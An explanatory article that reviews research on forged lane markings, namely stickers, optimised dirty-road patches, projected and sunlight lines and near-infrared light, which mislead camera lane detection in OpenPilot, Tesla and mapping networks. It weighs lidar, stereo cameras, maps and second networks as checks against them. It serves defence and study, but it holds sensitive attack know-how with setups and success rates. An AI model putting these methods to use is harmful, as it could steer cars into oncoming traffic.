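# Checking camera lane detection against lidar, radar, other cameras and surrounding traffic

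## How can a mark on the road mislead a car, and what would count as independent evidence?

Automated lane centering is a driver-assistance function that continuously steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. Tesla, Cadillac, Honda, Toyota and Volvo have all sold cars with it. It counts as Level 2 on the driving automation scale published by the engineering body SAE International, which means the car steers while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Most such systems find the lane with a camera behind the windshield, so their steering depends on how the road surface looks, and anyone who can reach the road can change that. A forged marking is anything a person puts on the road, or projects onto it, so that a car detects a false lane line, detects a real one in the wrong place, or fails to detect it.

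A car can check the lane its camera detects against another source, such as laser reflections from the paint, radar echoes from a guardrail, a second camera, or the paths of surrounding vehicles. This helps only if the forged marking doesn't affect the other source too, which depends on how the marking works.

### From the camera image to the steering wheel

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical design in three steps. The first is lane detection. Software crops the camera image to the road ahead, a neural network picks out points on the lane lines, and a curve-fitting routine joins the points into a left and a right curve. Because lane lines change little between frames, many of these networks also use information from earlier frames to steady the result.

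The next step is lateral control. The software plots a desired path, usually midway between the two curves, and calculates the steering angle needed to follow it at the car's current speed. In the last step, actuation, a motor turns the steering, but only by a limited amount at a time.

No later step rechecks the image, so if the detector bends the lane to the left, the desired path bends with it and the car follows. A limit on how fast the steering angle can change gives some protection against a momentary error. OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners add to an existing car by mounting a dashcam, issues steering commands 100 times a second. In the cars that Sato and colleagues considered, each command could change the steering angle by at most 0.25°, which allows 1.25° between camera frames. At 45 mph, that moves the car sideways by about 0.3 millimeters. A forged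 marking therefore has to keep fooling the detector frame after frame, while the car's own swerve changes the camera's view of it.

The driver is the remaining safeguard. Sato and colleagues used 2.5 seconds as drivers' average reaction time to a hazard. They calculated from typical American cars and lanes that a car centered in its lane crosses the line after drifting 0.735 meters on a highway or 0.285 meters on a local road. They counted an attack as successful if it made the car drift that far in under 2.5 seconds.

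### Four kinds of forged marking

Cameras, lidars and radars respond to different physical properties, so what a forged marking is made of affects how each sensor registers it. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) divides lane attacks into objects placed on the road and patterns cast on it. For comparing sensors, it is more useful to divide the attacks more finely, into added lines, printed patterns, projected light, and covered or removed lines.

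The simplest misleading marks are false lane lines made with paint, tape or stickers. The best-known case is Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), which examined a Tesla Model S 75 running 2018 software. The researchers first edited a camera image and found that adding three tiny squares to the road surface made the network detect a lane line with high confidence. They then pasted small stickers on the ground at an intersection. With Autosteer engaged, the car treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane line and headed into the oncoming lane on the far side.

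Tesla responded that the scenario was not realistic and that the driver should take over when the car fails to recognize lanes, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*. The first point has some merit, because an intersection has few real lines to compete with the false one, and Sato and colleagues objected that lane centering is not designed for intersections. They tried the same idea on roads with proper markings by digitally adding solid white lines to recorded footage and keeping the most effective of all possible placements. Lines within a 12-meter stretch succeeded in 2.5% of cases, and lines within a 36-meter stretch in about 54%. A drawn line is thus a weak attack where real lines are present, though *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) rates the danger as more severe than the success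 rate suggests, because almost anyone can draw one.

A printed pattern can mislead lane detection without resembling a line. The dirty road patch is a printed road covering that looks like dirt or wear, with a pattern computed to bend the lane that a neural network detects. Human drivers still see the true lane lines intact. In another attack, researchers drew a car out of its lane by putting a patch on the back of the lead vehicle, the one directly ahead in the same lane.

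A projector can put a false lane line on the road without adding any material to it. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Ben Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University projected false lane lines in front of a Tesla Model X, which steered into the lane of oncoming traffic. The driver then braked and took control, as the driver of a car with a Level 2 system is supposed to do. Power Systems Design reported that a drone projected the lines, but according to *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, an Ars Technica article reposted by the university, a person held the projector in the Tesla tests because local law restricted drones. The team had flown projectors on drones in earlier tests of a different driver-assistance device.

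Sunlight can project false lane lines onto a road. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes a canopy on private land with two slots cut in it. The canopy shades the road except for two bright stripes where sunlight passes through the slots, and lane detectors misidentify the stripes as painted lines.

An attacker can cover or remove a real line instead of adding a false one, but this has proved harder to do discreetly. Tencent Keen Security Lab made a Tesla lose the left line by surrounding it with patches, but judged that a driver would notice them. The researchers suspected that Tesla had trained its network on many broken and half-hidden lines, so that it could fill in missing parts. They then asked whether such a network would also detect a few squares as a line, which led them to the stickers.

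These differences also affect what other sensors detect. Road paint contains glass beads that reflect a laser's light back towards its source, and a sticker may or may not do the same. A beam of light projected onto the road does not change how the asphalt reflects the laser. An opaque cover hides the paint from both lasers and cameras.

### The dirty road patch study

The dirty road patch remains the most thoroughly documented of these attacks, but the software it targeted, OpenPilot 0.7.0, dates from December 2019. Sato and colleagues needed only one recorded drive along the chosen road to design a patch. Their program converted each camera frame into a view from above, added the patch to the road, and calculated where the car would steer in response. It then redrew the next frame from the car's new position, because each change in steering alters what the camera sees next.

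The program then adjusted the patch to make the car leave its lane as fast as possible. It could not optimize the steering angle directly, because the steering calculation does not supply the gradients that such optimization needs. The researchers substituted the slope of the desired path, summed over all frames $t$ and all points $d$ along the path:

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{d}\nabla\rho_t(d)$$

$\rho_t$ is the desired path at frame $t$. Increasing the sum bends the path left, and decreasing it bends the path right. Another term penalizes visible changes to the road. The patch could contain only grays darker than the lane paint. Where it covered a real lane line, the program redrew the line on top.

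The team used 40 recorded ten-second clips, half from highways and half from local roads, and tried to steer the car out of its lane once to the left and once to the right in each. The attack succeeded in 97.5% to 100% of these 80 cases, depending on how faint the pattern was, and the car left its lane after about 0.9 seconds on average. The patches were 5.4 meters wide and 24 to 36 meters long. When the patch was only 12 meters long, the success rate fell to 66%. Even with the most visible pattern, fewer than a quarter of 100 surveyed people with driving experience said they would take over before the patch took effect.

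The researchers obtained these figures by digitally inserting patches into footage. To test whether a printed patch would have the same effect, they built a paper road at one-twelfth scale and pointed OpenPilot's camera at it. The patch was expected to produce a steering angle of 23.4° to the left, and it produced 24.5°. Under twelve levels of light, from dusk to an overcast midday, the angle was between 20° and 24°.

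To see what would happen on the road, they used a driving simulator and an older version of OpenPilot, 0.6.6. The simulated car faced a concrete barrier to its left on a highway and an oncoming truck on a local road. They started the car from 18 points, combining two distances from the patch with nine positions across the lane, and ran each ten times. The car first corrected towards the middle of the lane, as it should, then swerved when it reached the patch. It hit the barrier or the truck in every run.

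The last experiment used a real car, a 2019 Toyota Camry with OpenPilot installed, on a dead-end road at about 28 mph. Cardboard boxes stood just outside the lane. The Camry hit them in all ten attacked runs, five times head-on and five times with its side, and touched none in ten runs without the attack. The researchers fed a recorded attack into the software at the output of the lane detection model instead of putting a patch on the road, partly because laying and cleaning up a printed patch would have meant blocking the road. The trials therefore show what a car does once its lane detector has gone wrong, but not that a full-size patch makes a moving car's detector go wrong. Sato and colleagues acknowledged that they had never tested the whole chain, from printed patch to collision, on a real road.

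They also tried five ways of cleaning up the camera image before it reached the network, including blurring, added noise and compression. Each could weaken the attack, but only at settings that also disrupted normal driving. At settings that left normal lane keeping intact, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. Results like these led researchers to look for evidence outside the image rather than try to repair it.

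### Tests on newer systems

OpenPilot has changed since 2019, and the sunlight attack is the clearest test of a later version. The researchers mounted a newer OpenPilot device, running version 0.9.5, in a 2022 Honda Civic. In a closed area, they marked out a lane with two 20-meter lines and hung their slotted canopy beside it. The device detected the true lines at first, then detected a bright stripe in place of one line, then in place of the other, and steered the car into cardboard barriers. The setup cost less than $250. However, the true lines were only 1.6 meters apart, less than half the width of a standard 3.6-meter highway lane, so the test conditions differed considerably from those on an ordinary road.

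In the same study's simulations, a single false stripe never led the car away. The software classified the stripe as a lane line, but as the car moved on, the software went back to the remaining true line or the curb, and the drive continued safely. Only two parallel stripes, enclosing a complete false lane, led the car away. The curb acted as a partial check even though the same camera detected it, but a more complete false lane could override it. Tracking the lines over many frames with a Kalman filter, a standard method for smoothing noisy measurements, kept the detectors from accepting a false line in 58.5% to 68% of cases. The researchers left combining several sensors for future work.

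As with the single stripe, a network can make the mistake the attacker wants without the car doing anything dangerous. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier finding that attacks which hide an object from the detector more than 70% of the time can still have no effect on a complete driving system, because tracking, planning and control compensate for the error. Attack success rates measured on lane detectors alone therefore overstate the danger to some degree.

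Newer designs can also be attacked. Some recent systems replace the separate lane detector with a single network that turns sensor data into a planned trajectory. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed patches against several such planners on recorded drives. The patches disturbed all of them, and even the most resistant planner showed a drop of 10.2% on one drive. The patches were not specifically lane markings. In another recent approach, online map construction, the car uses its own sensors to build a local map of lane dividers and road boundaries while driving. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* reports what it describes as the first physical attack on such systems, carried out from the roadside.

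### The warning that stayed silent

The Camry had four other functions that might have prevented the collisions: lane departure warning and adaptive cruise control from OpenPilot, and forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking from Toyota. *Deployability Improvement, Stealthiness User Study, and Safety Impact Assessment on Real Vehicle* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes what each one did.

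A lane departure warning is meant to alert the driver when the car drifts over its line. OpenPilot's warning did not go off in any of the ten runs because it relied on the same lane detector that guided the steering. When the detected lane shifted left, the car moved left with it, so the system still measured the car as being inside its lane.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single fault defeats two protections that look separate. If two lane sources each fail once in a hundred drives for unrelated reasons, both will fail on the same drive about once in ten thousand drives. But if one forged marking causes both to fail, they fail together every time the car meets that marking, and the second source gives no protection against it.

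Independent evidence is evidence of the lane's position that the forged marking does not also corrupt. Whether a sensor is independent therefore depends on the marking. A lidar, which measures returned laser light, may be independent of the camera when the false line is projected but may share the camera's error when the line is reflective tape. Sensors with separate housings, suppliers or computers are not independent if they all rely on the same visible pattern.

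Toyota's forward collision warning did not share OpenPilot's lane detector, and it sounded in five of the ten runs. But it responds to obstacles and gives no information about where the lane is, and it sounded on average only 0.46 seconds before impact. Emergency braking never engaged. Sato and colleagues suggest that Toyota sets it to act only when a collision is almost certain, to avoid braking by mistake. So a source that the forged marking does not affect may still be of little use, because it measures something other than the lane or because it responds too late. With a dirty road patch, the car was out of its lane after about 0.9 seconds, which leaves little time to respond.

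The Teslas in the earlier demonstrations also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but these did not help. Tencent Keen Security Lab concluded that the car steered by lane recognition alone, and so by its cameras alone. The Model X also slowed for a projected image of a pedestrian, which its radar could not have confirmed. Paganini (2020), in an article also titled *Phantom of the ADAS*, reproduced answers in which Nassi's team attributed this to a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car treats what the camera detects as real even when no other sensor confirms it. The policy is easy to defend for a pedestrian, but it means that a car can have a second sensor without letting it overrule the first.

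### The dispute over adding sensors

When Sato and colleagues considered defenses in 2021, they thought a second sensor could work in principle. Lidar picks up small differences in how paint and asphalt reflect light, and other researchers had already used it to detect lanes. But they objected to the price, then at least $4,000 for a unit suitable for automated driving. They thought it more feasible to compare the detected lane with a detailed map of the road, but acknowledged that such maps are costly to make and keep current.

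Three years later, some of the same researchers were more skeptical. In *A Cross-Verification Approach with Publicly Available Map for Detecting Off-Road Attacks*, Sato, Wang and colleagues (2024) still mention cost but add two objections that cheaper hardware would not remove. They argue that sensors other than cameras are fundamentally ill suited to reading patterns on a road surface, and that each new sensor may give attackers another target, since nobody can guarantee that it is more secure than the camera.

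A sensor that cannot detect surface patterns has the advantage of missing the dirty road patch, but if it also misses the genuine line, it cannot provide a lane estimate to replace the camera's. The check needs a sensor that detects something true about the lane, such as the paint's reflectivity or the road edge (a curb, guardrail or verge), without detecting the forged marking. Whether lidar and radar can do this has to be measured, and the answer may well differ between a sticker and a beam of light.

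The second objection has a factual basis, since researchers have deceived or jammed lidars, radars and ultrasonic sensors in earlier work, much of which the 2021 paper lists. How much this matters depends on how the car uses the second source. If a false reading from either sensor can shift the car's estimate of the lane, an attacker can choose the easier target, and the car is less secure than with the camera alone. If the car uses the second source only to accept or reject the camera's lane, an attacker who wants to steer the car has to deceive both consistently. Deceiving the second source alone would cause false alarms, which are a nuisance and possibly a hazard, but less dangerous than sending the car into the oncoming lane.

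Sato, Wang and colleagues proposed a cross-check that needs no additional sensor. Their system, LaneGuard, takes the route from a public map such as OpenStreetMap, shifts it to pass through the car's satellite position, and measures the area between that route and the detected lane center over the next 20 meters. It reports an attack if the area is large. In simulation, LaneGuard caught 89% of dirty road patch attacks and raised false alarms in 12% of ordinary driving. It raised no false alarms in a trial on a real highway. The map is independent evidence because a forged marking cannot alter it, but the satellite position can also be spoofed.

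Its weakness is precision. The alarm threshold is about 90 square meters, which over 20 meters of road means an average gap of 4.5 meters between map and camera. A false lane exactly one highway lane (3.6 meters) to the side for the whole distance would produce an area of only 72 square meters and raise no alarm. The dirty road patch bends the detected lane sharply enough to exceed the threshold. Two stripes of sunlight that lead a car gently into the next lane probably would not exceed it. A second source would have to locate the lane with an error well under one lane width to catch them.

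## Why do extra cameras offer little check against a mark on the road?

A forged marking lies on the road in view of all the car's forward cameras, so a second camera tends to repeat the first one's mistake. If both detect a line, something on the road looks like a line, and it may be paint, tape or a beam of light. A second camera can still place a lane line far more precisely than a public map can, and several cars on sale already carry more than one forward camera.

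### Two views of a flat surface

Take a camera at height $h$ above a flat road, pointing straight ahead. Its focal length $f$, measured in pixels, sets how large things appear in the image. A point on the road at distance $Z$ ahead and $X$ to the right appears at

$$u = \frac{fX}{Z}, \qquad v = \frac{fh}{Z}$$

where $u$ counts pixels to the right of the image's center and $v$ counts pixels below the horizon. Software can run these equations backwards. The row gives the distance, $Z = fh/v$, and the column then gives the sideways position, $X = uh/v$. This is how a single camera can place a lane line on the road at all, and it works only if the road really is flat. *Some Aspects of Geometric Computer Vision for Analysing Dynamical Scenes* (2019) describes flat ground as the most common scene model, and names the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye among its many users.

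Now add a second camera at the same height, a distance $B$ to the right. The same point appears in the same row of its image, but further left by

$$d = \frac{fB}{Z}$$

This shift is the disparity, and $B$ is the baseline. Stereo vision finds matching spots in the two images, measures the disparity and calculates the distance from it. For a point on the road, substituting $Z = fh/v$ gives

$$d = \frac{B}{h}\,v$$

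Each row of the road shifts sideways between the left and right pictures by an amount that depends only on the row, the baseline and the camera height. Software could therefore produce the right camera's picture of the road from the left camera's, apart from noise, gloss and hidden areas.

Such a mapping between two views of a plane is a homography. *Monocular Road Planar Parallax Estimation* (2021) gives the general form, which also covers cameras that point in different directions:

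$$\mathbf{H} = \mathbf{K}\left(\mathbf{R} + \frac{\mathbf{T}\vec{\mathbf{N}}^T}{h_c}\right)\mathbf{K}^{-1}$$

$\mathbf{K}$ describes the lens, $\mathbf{R}$ and $\mathbf{T}$ are the rotation and displacement between the two views, $\vec{\mathbf{N}}$ is the direction perpendicular to the road, and $h_c$ is the camera's height above the road. The formula has no term for the surface material, so it applies to a strip of tape exactly as it does to paint.

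The two views can also come from one camera at two moments, with the car's motion supplying $\mathbf{T}$, so watching a mark for longer adds no geometric check either. *Optical Flow in Mostly Rigid Scenes* (2017) explains that once software has aligned two images to a plane, points on that plane show no remaining motion. Genuine and forged lines both lie on the plane of the road, so the remaining motion is zero for both.

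A pattern computed to mislead a neural network from one viewpoint might in principle fail from a slightly different one. Sato and colleagues checked this on their one-twelfth-scale paper road, where the dirty road patch kept its effect from 45 viewing angles. This is expected, because they designed the patch to keep working while the car drifts out of a highway lane. A second camera 0.3 meters from the first is well within the range of positions the car passes through as it drifts. The test used a single camera and a single lane detector, so it is evidence about adding viewpoints, not about adding a different detector.

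### Could stereo measure the thickness of a patch?

Stereo vision measures height, and a printed patch sits slightly above the road because the sheet has some thickness. Simple arithmetic can show whether stereo vision could measure this height. For cameras with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a baseline of 0.3 meters, mounted 1.4 meters above the road, a point on the road 20 meters ahead lies 70 pixels below the horizon and has a disparity of 15 pixels.

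Cover that point with a sheet 2 millimeters thick. The line of sight that used to meet the asphalt at 20 meters now meets the sheet about 2.9 centimeters sooner. For a sheet of thickness $t$, the disparity in that row rises by

$$\Delta d \approx d\,\frac{t}{h} = 15 \times \frac{0.002}{1.4} \approx 0.02 \text{ pixels}$$

*StereoNet* (2018), a neural network for stereo matching, reached a precision of 0.03 pixels on synthetic images, roughly ten times finer than traditional methods. That figure counts only pixels the network had already matched correctly to the nearest whole pixel. Real cameras add calibration error, because the lenses do not point quite where the software assumes. *See far with TPNET* (2018) cites measurements in which calibration error alone produced an average disparity error of up to 0.1 pixels. *Stereo Accuracy and Error Modeling*, a technical note from the camera maker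 Teledyne Vision Solutions, gives 0.06 to 0.08 pixels for almost all its cameras with 640 × 480 pixels, and 0.1 to 0.15 for those with 1024 × 768. In the example above, an error of 0.1 pixels amounts to about 9 millimeters of height, more than four times the thickness of the sheet.

A longer focal length helps somewhat. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a typical truck camera pair with the same 0.3-meter baseline and a focal length of 2,000 pixels. With that pair, the sheet would change the disparity by 0.04 pixels, still less than the calibration errors above.

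Getting closer helps more, since disparity grows as distance shrinks. *FastRSR* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed the height of the road between 2.2 and 7.1 meters ahead, with an average error of 1.72 centimeters using one camera and 0.495 centimeters using two. The second camera is clearly useful for measuring bumps and potholes. But the stereo error is still more than twice the thickness of the sheet, and 36.8% of the measured squares were off by more than half a centimeter.

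These were also favorable conditions. According to *CARD* (2026), the images came from a dataset whose cameras look down at only the road surface, unlike ordinary forward driving cameras. A car at 45 mph covers 7.1 meters in about a third of a second, so a measurement confined to that stretch would come late. Height is much less certain with the cameras that surround a typical research vehicle. *BReD* (Wang, 2026) used six of them to reconstruct the road in four recorded scenes, with a typical height error (root mean square) of 7.34 centimeters.

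A designer might still improve on these figures. The dirty road patch covers a large area, so software could average over thousands of pixels to reduce random error. Stereo systems already average over hundreds of pixels to measure the distance to a faraway vehicle. Software could also compare the patch with the asphalt beside it, which would cancel much of the calibration error common to both.

But a 2-millimeter step would be weak evidence that a mark is fake. Real lane paint is also a thin layer on the asphalt, nearly as flat as the sheet, and road repairs leave steps too. A projected line has no thickness, but a badly worn painted line has hardly any either. Better stereo cameras might detect an unusually large sheet, but the car would still have no rule for telling a real line from a strip of tape.

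### What stereo does detect

Extra cameras offer little check on road markings partly because engineers wanted stereo vision in cars to find things a car could hit. In the 1990s, a group at the University of Parma built a test vehicle, ARGO, whose software detected both lanes and obstacles. *Real-Time Obstacle Detection using Stereo Vision*, by Bertozzi, Broggi and Fascioli, describes the obstacle detection. The software converted the left and right images into views from above, as though everything in them lay flat on the road, and took the difference between them. Flat asphalt cancels out, but a car or a pedestrian leaves a large difference because it stands above the road.

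*The GOLD System*, from the University of Parma, defines an obstacle as anything that rises from the road surface, so a forged line counts as part of the road. The method works as intended when it ignores one, because a car that braked for flat marks would brake for every arrow and crosswalk.

Stereo did help ARGO's lane detection in one way. The University of Parma's *GOLD* explains that the obstacle software passed on the position and size of whatever it found, and the lane software skipped that area so that an obstacle's shape could not be mistaken for part of a marking. The same step ought to weaken the attack that uses a patch on the back of the lead vehicle, because stereo would place the patch on an upright surface several meters away, where no lane line can be.

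*EyeDAS* (2022) applies a similar idea to flat pictures of objects, which a driver-assistance system may mistake for the real thing. A Tesla, for example, stopped in the road for a stop sign shown on a digital billboard. A test of whether an object is solid should also expose a projected pedestrian like the one that slowed the Model X. It would not help against the projected lane line in the same experiments, because a real lane line is flat too.

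Stereo distance measurements can also be attacked. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered the whole surface of a vehicle with a computed texture. The texture appeared consistently in both views because it was on a real surface, but it still misled the distance estimate. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reports large disparity errors from patches in real scenes under a range of conditions. Someone who lays a false lane line doesn't need to corrupt the distance measurements, but these attacks are a reason not to treat agreement between two views as proof that the interpretation is right.

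### A second camera with a different network

If a second camera fed a different network from the one the dirty road patch targets, that network might well detect the true lane, and the disagreement would show that something was wrong.

The benefit here comes from the second network, which can use the same camera as the first. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes comparing the outputs of two networks with different tasks. One draws boxes around objects and the other outlines them pixel by pixel, so a pattern that causes an error in one may not affect the other. The paper covers objects on the road, and lane detectors may behave differently.

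Different networks can also make the same mistake. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* compared two networks with different designs on 100 scenes in which one side of the road turned off and the other ran straight. Without any interference, one network reported a symmetric road in about a third of the scenes and the other in 60 of them. An attacker who knows both networks could also compute a pattern that fools both, though that is presumably harder than fooling one.

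None of this applies to a plain false line. White tape fools a detector because it looks like a lane line, not because it exploits a quirk in one network's training. A network that ignored the tape would probably ignore real lines too, so any competent detector should report it. The same is true of a projected line or a stripe of sunlight.

### Interference that reaches only one lens

Extra cameras are more useful when the fault is in one camera's view and not on the road. Mud on one lens, or a laser aimed at it, produces a mark in that camera's image but not in the other's. No spot on the road would explain both images, so the false line fails a comparison that a marking forged on the road would pass.

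Reflections can also fail the stereo check. Suppose a street lamp 6 meters high stands 106 meters ahead on a wet night. With the camera heights used above, its reflection appears on the road about 20 meters away, as a bright streak that a detector might take for paint. Stereo could easily reject the streak because its light comes from the lamp, giving it a disparity of about 3 pixels where the road surface would have 15.

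This works only if the cameras are different enough. Two cameras side by side behind one windshield face the same low sun and may look through the same dirt, so a camera elsewhere on the car is a better safeguard against both. The software must also cope with losing a view. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* cites earlier tests in which networks that build a map from several cameras performed markedly worse in bad weather and when sensors failed.

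A projected lane line is an intermediate case. The asphalt scatters the light in all directions, so two similar cameras record the line in the same place. But if the cameras differ in exposure time or color sensitivity, a faint or flickering projection might appear in only one of them, which would give the car a reason to distrust the line. This benefit is plausible but hasn't been measured, and a bright, steady projection would remove it.

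Attacks with near-infrared light are better evidence that the choice of camera matters. People can barely see this light, but many camera sensors register it. In *TwinIR*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) used it to disturb a test vehicle's cameras, which lacked infrared-blocking filters. The interference was hardly visible in an ordinary smartphone photograph of the scene. A second camera with such a filter would probably have disagreed with the first, although Hu and colleagues did not test that defense.

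### Help from the rest of the scene

The main finding of *TwinIR* concerns another way cameras can correct an error, which is to infer the shape of one road boundary from another. Hu and colleagues studied three networks for online map construction, MapTR, MGMap and DAMap, each of which uses six cameras around the car. An earlier attack had used a single light to disturb the view of one road boundary at a fork or turn. It failed in some scenes because, although the network lost the local evidence of the turn, it recovered the true shape of the road from another visible boundary with the same curve. Hu and colleagues call this cross-boundary compensation.

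They then disturbed the second boundary as well. They tested 100 frames of roads whose two sides differ in shape, taken from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. The researchers added the light to the images digitally and gave the resulting maps to a route planner. First, they tried to make a turn look straight and counted how often the planner could no longer reach its destination. They also tried to make a turn appear too early and counted how often the planned path became unsafe by crossing the real edge of the road.

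| Network | Destination unreachable: no attack | One light | Two lights | Unsafe path: no attack | One light | Two lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGMap | 26% | 40% | 51% | 13% | 26% | 32% |
| MapTR | 27% | 44% | 55% | 10% | 27% | 30% |
| DAMap | 26% | 41% | 53% | 14% | 25% | 33% |

On these difficult roads, errors in the maps blocked about a quarter of destinations before anyone interfered. One light added 14 to 17 percentage points to that, and a second added another 11 or 12. The second light had a smaller effect on unsafe paths, adding 3 to 8 points.

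Two lights could do more damage than one just because they spoil more of the picture. The search also kept the second light only when it brought the map closer to the attacker's goal, which biases the comparison toward two lights. But a further test, which measured mapping accuracy with up to five lights, supports Hu and colleagues' explanation. For the error that straightens a turn, the second light lowered the networks' average precision by 1.2 to 2.2 points, while the third, fourth and fifth together lowered it by at most 0.7. If the amount of light were responsible, the later lights should have lowered it more. A comparison with a second light aimed at an unrelated part of the scene would be more direct evidence.

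Hu and colleagues also produced both kinds of error with a real vehicle in a closed test field, though they report only example images and maps, with no success rate. The vehicle used its four lidars only to stop before a collision, not to build the map.

Under a single light, the network recovered the disturbed boundary by inferring its shape from a different boundary elsewhere in the scene, not by looking at the same spot through another camera. The six cameras point in different directions and overlap only near the edges of their images. One sufficiently wide camera could have supplied the same evidence, so the recovery does not show that redundant cameras helped. Extra cameras help in this way when they bring more of the surroundings into view.

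Inferring a boundary from its surroundings can also go wrong. The networks in the 2025 study tended to draw a fork as a straight road because the opposite side was straight, and the attack that makes a turn appear straight on the map depends on leaving that straight side visible. So a second boundary makes the map more accurate only if its shape matches that of the boundary in doubt.

Hu and colleagues tested light aimed at cameras, not marks on the road, but the sunlight experiments described earlier had a similar result, in which one false stripe failed and two succeeded. A forged marking has to compete with everything else the cameras can see of the road's shape. Clear curbs and a second painted line are a real obstacle for an attacker, but on bare asphalt with one faded line, a car with six cameras may have little more information than a car with one.

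## What does a lidar see of a painted line, and could it expose a forged one?

A lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. It also records the strength of each return, called lidar intensity, which distinguishes a painted line from the asphalt around it. Because a lidar supplies its own light, a false line made by a projector or sunlight should have no effect on it. A lidar offers less protection against a forged line made of solid material, and almost none if the material is real road paint or reflective tape.

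### How paint returns laser light

Lidars for cars use near-infrared light, which people can't see. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) compares nine lidar models, seven of which use a wavelength of 905 nanometers. Some other lidars use 1,550 nanometers.

Bare asphalt returns little of this light. The beam from a lidar 1.8 meters above the road hits the surface 20 meters ahead at about 5°, which spreads each pulse over a long strip, and the rough surface scatters it in all directions. A painted line returns more because road crews drop glass beads onto the wet paint. Each bead focuses incoming light onto the paint behind it and sends the reflection back roughly toward its source. This retroreflection makes lines bright in a driver's own headlights, and it works for a laser too.

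Road engineers measure the effect with a coefficient, $R_L$, which divides the brightness of the line, viewed from near the light source, by the light falling on it. The unit is millicandelas per square meter per lux. For an ideal matt surface, which has no beads and scatters light evenly, the same quantity is

$$R_L = 1000 \times \frac{\rho \sin\beta}{\pi}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of light the surface reflects and $\beta$ is the angle between the beam and the road. This allows a rough comparison between real markings and surfaces without beads, here for a lidar 1.8 meters up and a point 20 meters ahead.

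| Surface | $R_L$ | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Textured line with premium beads | 749 | Measured |
| Retroreflective tape | 352 | Measured |
| Flat line with standard beads | 201 | Measured |
| Conventional line on a test field in Dresden | 50 | Measured |
| Matt white surface reflecting 80% | 23 | Calculated |
| Asphalt reflecting 30% | 9 | Calculated |

*Effect of road marking materials on LiDAR response* (2023) gives the values for the two beaded lines. The values for the tape and the conventional line come from *Empirical Evaluation of a Novel Lane Marking Type for Camera and LiDAR*, by Eckelmann, Trautmann and colleagues. The instruments that measure $R_L$ light the road at a flatter angle than this lidar would, so the table gives the order of magnitude, not exact ratios.

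Retroreflectivity predicts lidar intensity fairly well on real roads. *Leveraging LiDAR Intensity to Evaluate Roadway Pavement Markings* (2021) compared lidar and retroreflectometer readings taken while driving 70 miles of Indiana highway. On the part without sealed cracks, differences in retroreflectivity accounted for 87% of the variation in lidar intensity along the right edge line and 63% along the broken center line. Worn stretches gave low readings on both instruments.

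How white a line looks is a much poorer guide. In the 2023 study, the flat line with standard beads was brighter in daylight, scoring 192 against 141 for the textured line. Yet over 25 drives, the lidar's median intensity was 56% higher for the textured line. Three of the study's authors work for a company that makes road markings, so its praise of premium beads calls for some caution. But the result illustrates why a lidar can be a useful check on a camera, since two lines that look alike can return very different amounts of laser light.

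These differences are also smaller in the lidar's reported intensity values. The textured line had 3.7 times the retroreflectivity of the flat one but only 1.56 times the intensity. A forged line that returns a tenth as much light as paint may therefore show more than a tenth of the paint's intensity.

### From laser points to lane lines

A lidar produces a cloud of points, each with a position and an intensity, and software has to find the lines in it. In *Road Markings Segmentation from LIDAR Point Clouds using Reflectivity Information*, Certad, Morales-Alvarez and Olaverri-Monreal (2022) describe a classical detector, in which engineers specify every step by hand. They tested it on a Toyota RAV4 with a lidar that scans in 64 stacked layers.

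The software first discards the layers that point above the horizon and any points well above or below road height. It then looks for the road surface with RANSAC, a method that repeatedly fits a plane to a few points and keeps the plane that fits the most points. Next it groups neighboring points where the surface tilts in the same direction to within 2°, which removes curbs and sidewalks.

What remains is road, some of it painted. The software separates paint from asphalt by choosing an intensity threshold for each layer, because two layers may report different values for the same material. Otsu's method tries each possible threshold $t$ and keeps the one that maximizes

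$$q\,(1-q)\,(m_{\text{high}} - m_{\text{low}})^2$$

Here $q$ is the share of points at or above the threshold, which the software treats as marking, and $1-q$ is the share below it, which it treats as road. The average values of the two groups are $m_{\text{high}}$ and $m_{\text{low}}$. The result is largest when the threshold splits the points into two clearly different groups. Finally, the software fits straight lines to the bright points and drops any line with too few points.

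Certad and colleagues scored the detector with F1, which combines the share of reported points that are correct with the share of true points found. The score was 95.5% with reflectivity, an intensity value that the lidar corrects for distance, and 91.7% with raw intensity. Driving towards a low sun made no noticeable difference. The detector's main problem on the highway was broken center lines, which at 100 km/h sometimes had too few laser points for the software to keep them.

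Correcting the intensities matters more on concrete, which is brighter than asphalt and so contrasts less with the paint. In *LiDAR-based Lane Marking Extraction through Intensity Thresholding and Deep Learning Approaches*, Cheng, Patel and colleagues divided the road into small cells and compared what different lasers recorded in each. They replaced each value a laser reported with the average that the other lasers had recorded in the cells where it reported that value. This raised the F1 score of a simple threshold from 65.9% to 76.0% on concrete and from 72.9% to 77.9% on asphalt.

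A neural network did better than either threshold. Cheng and colleagues turned the point clouds into overhead images and trained the network on 1,183 of them, which their software had labeled. It scored about 85% on both surfaces. The network learned the typical shape and position of a line as well as its brightness, so it could find a worn edge line that the thresholds missed.

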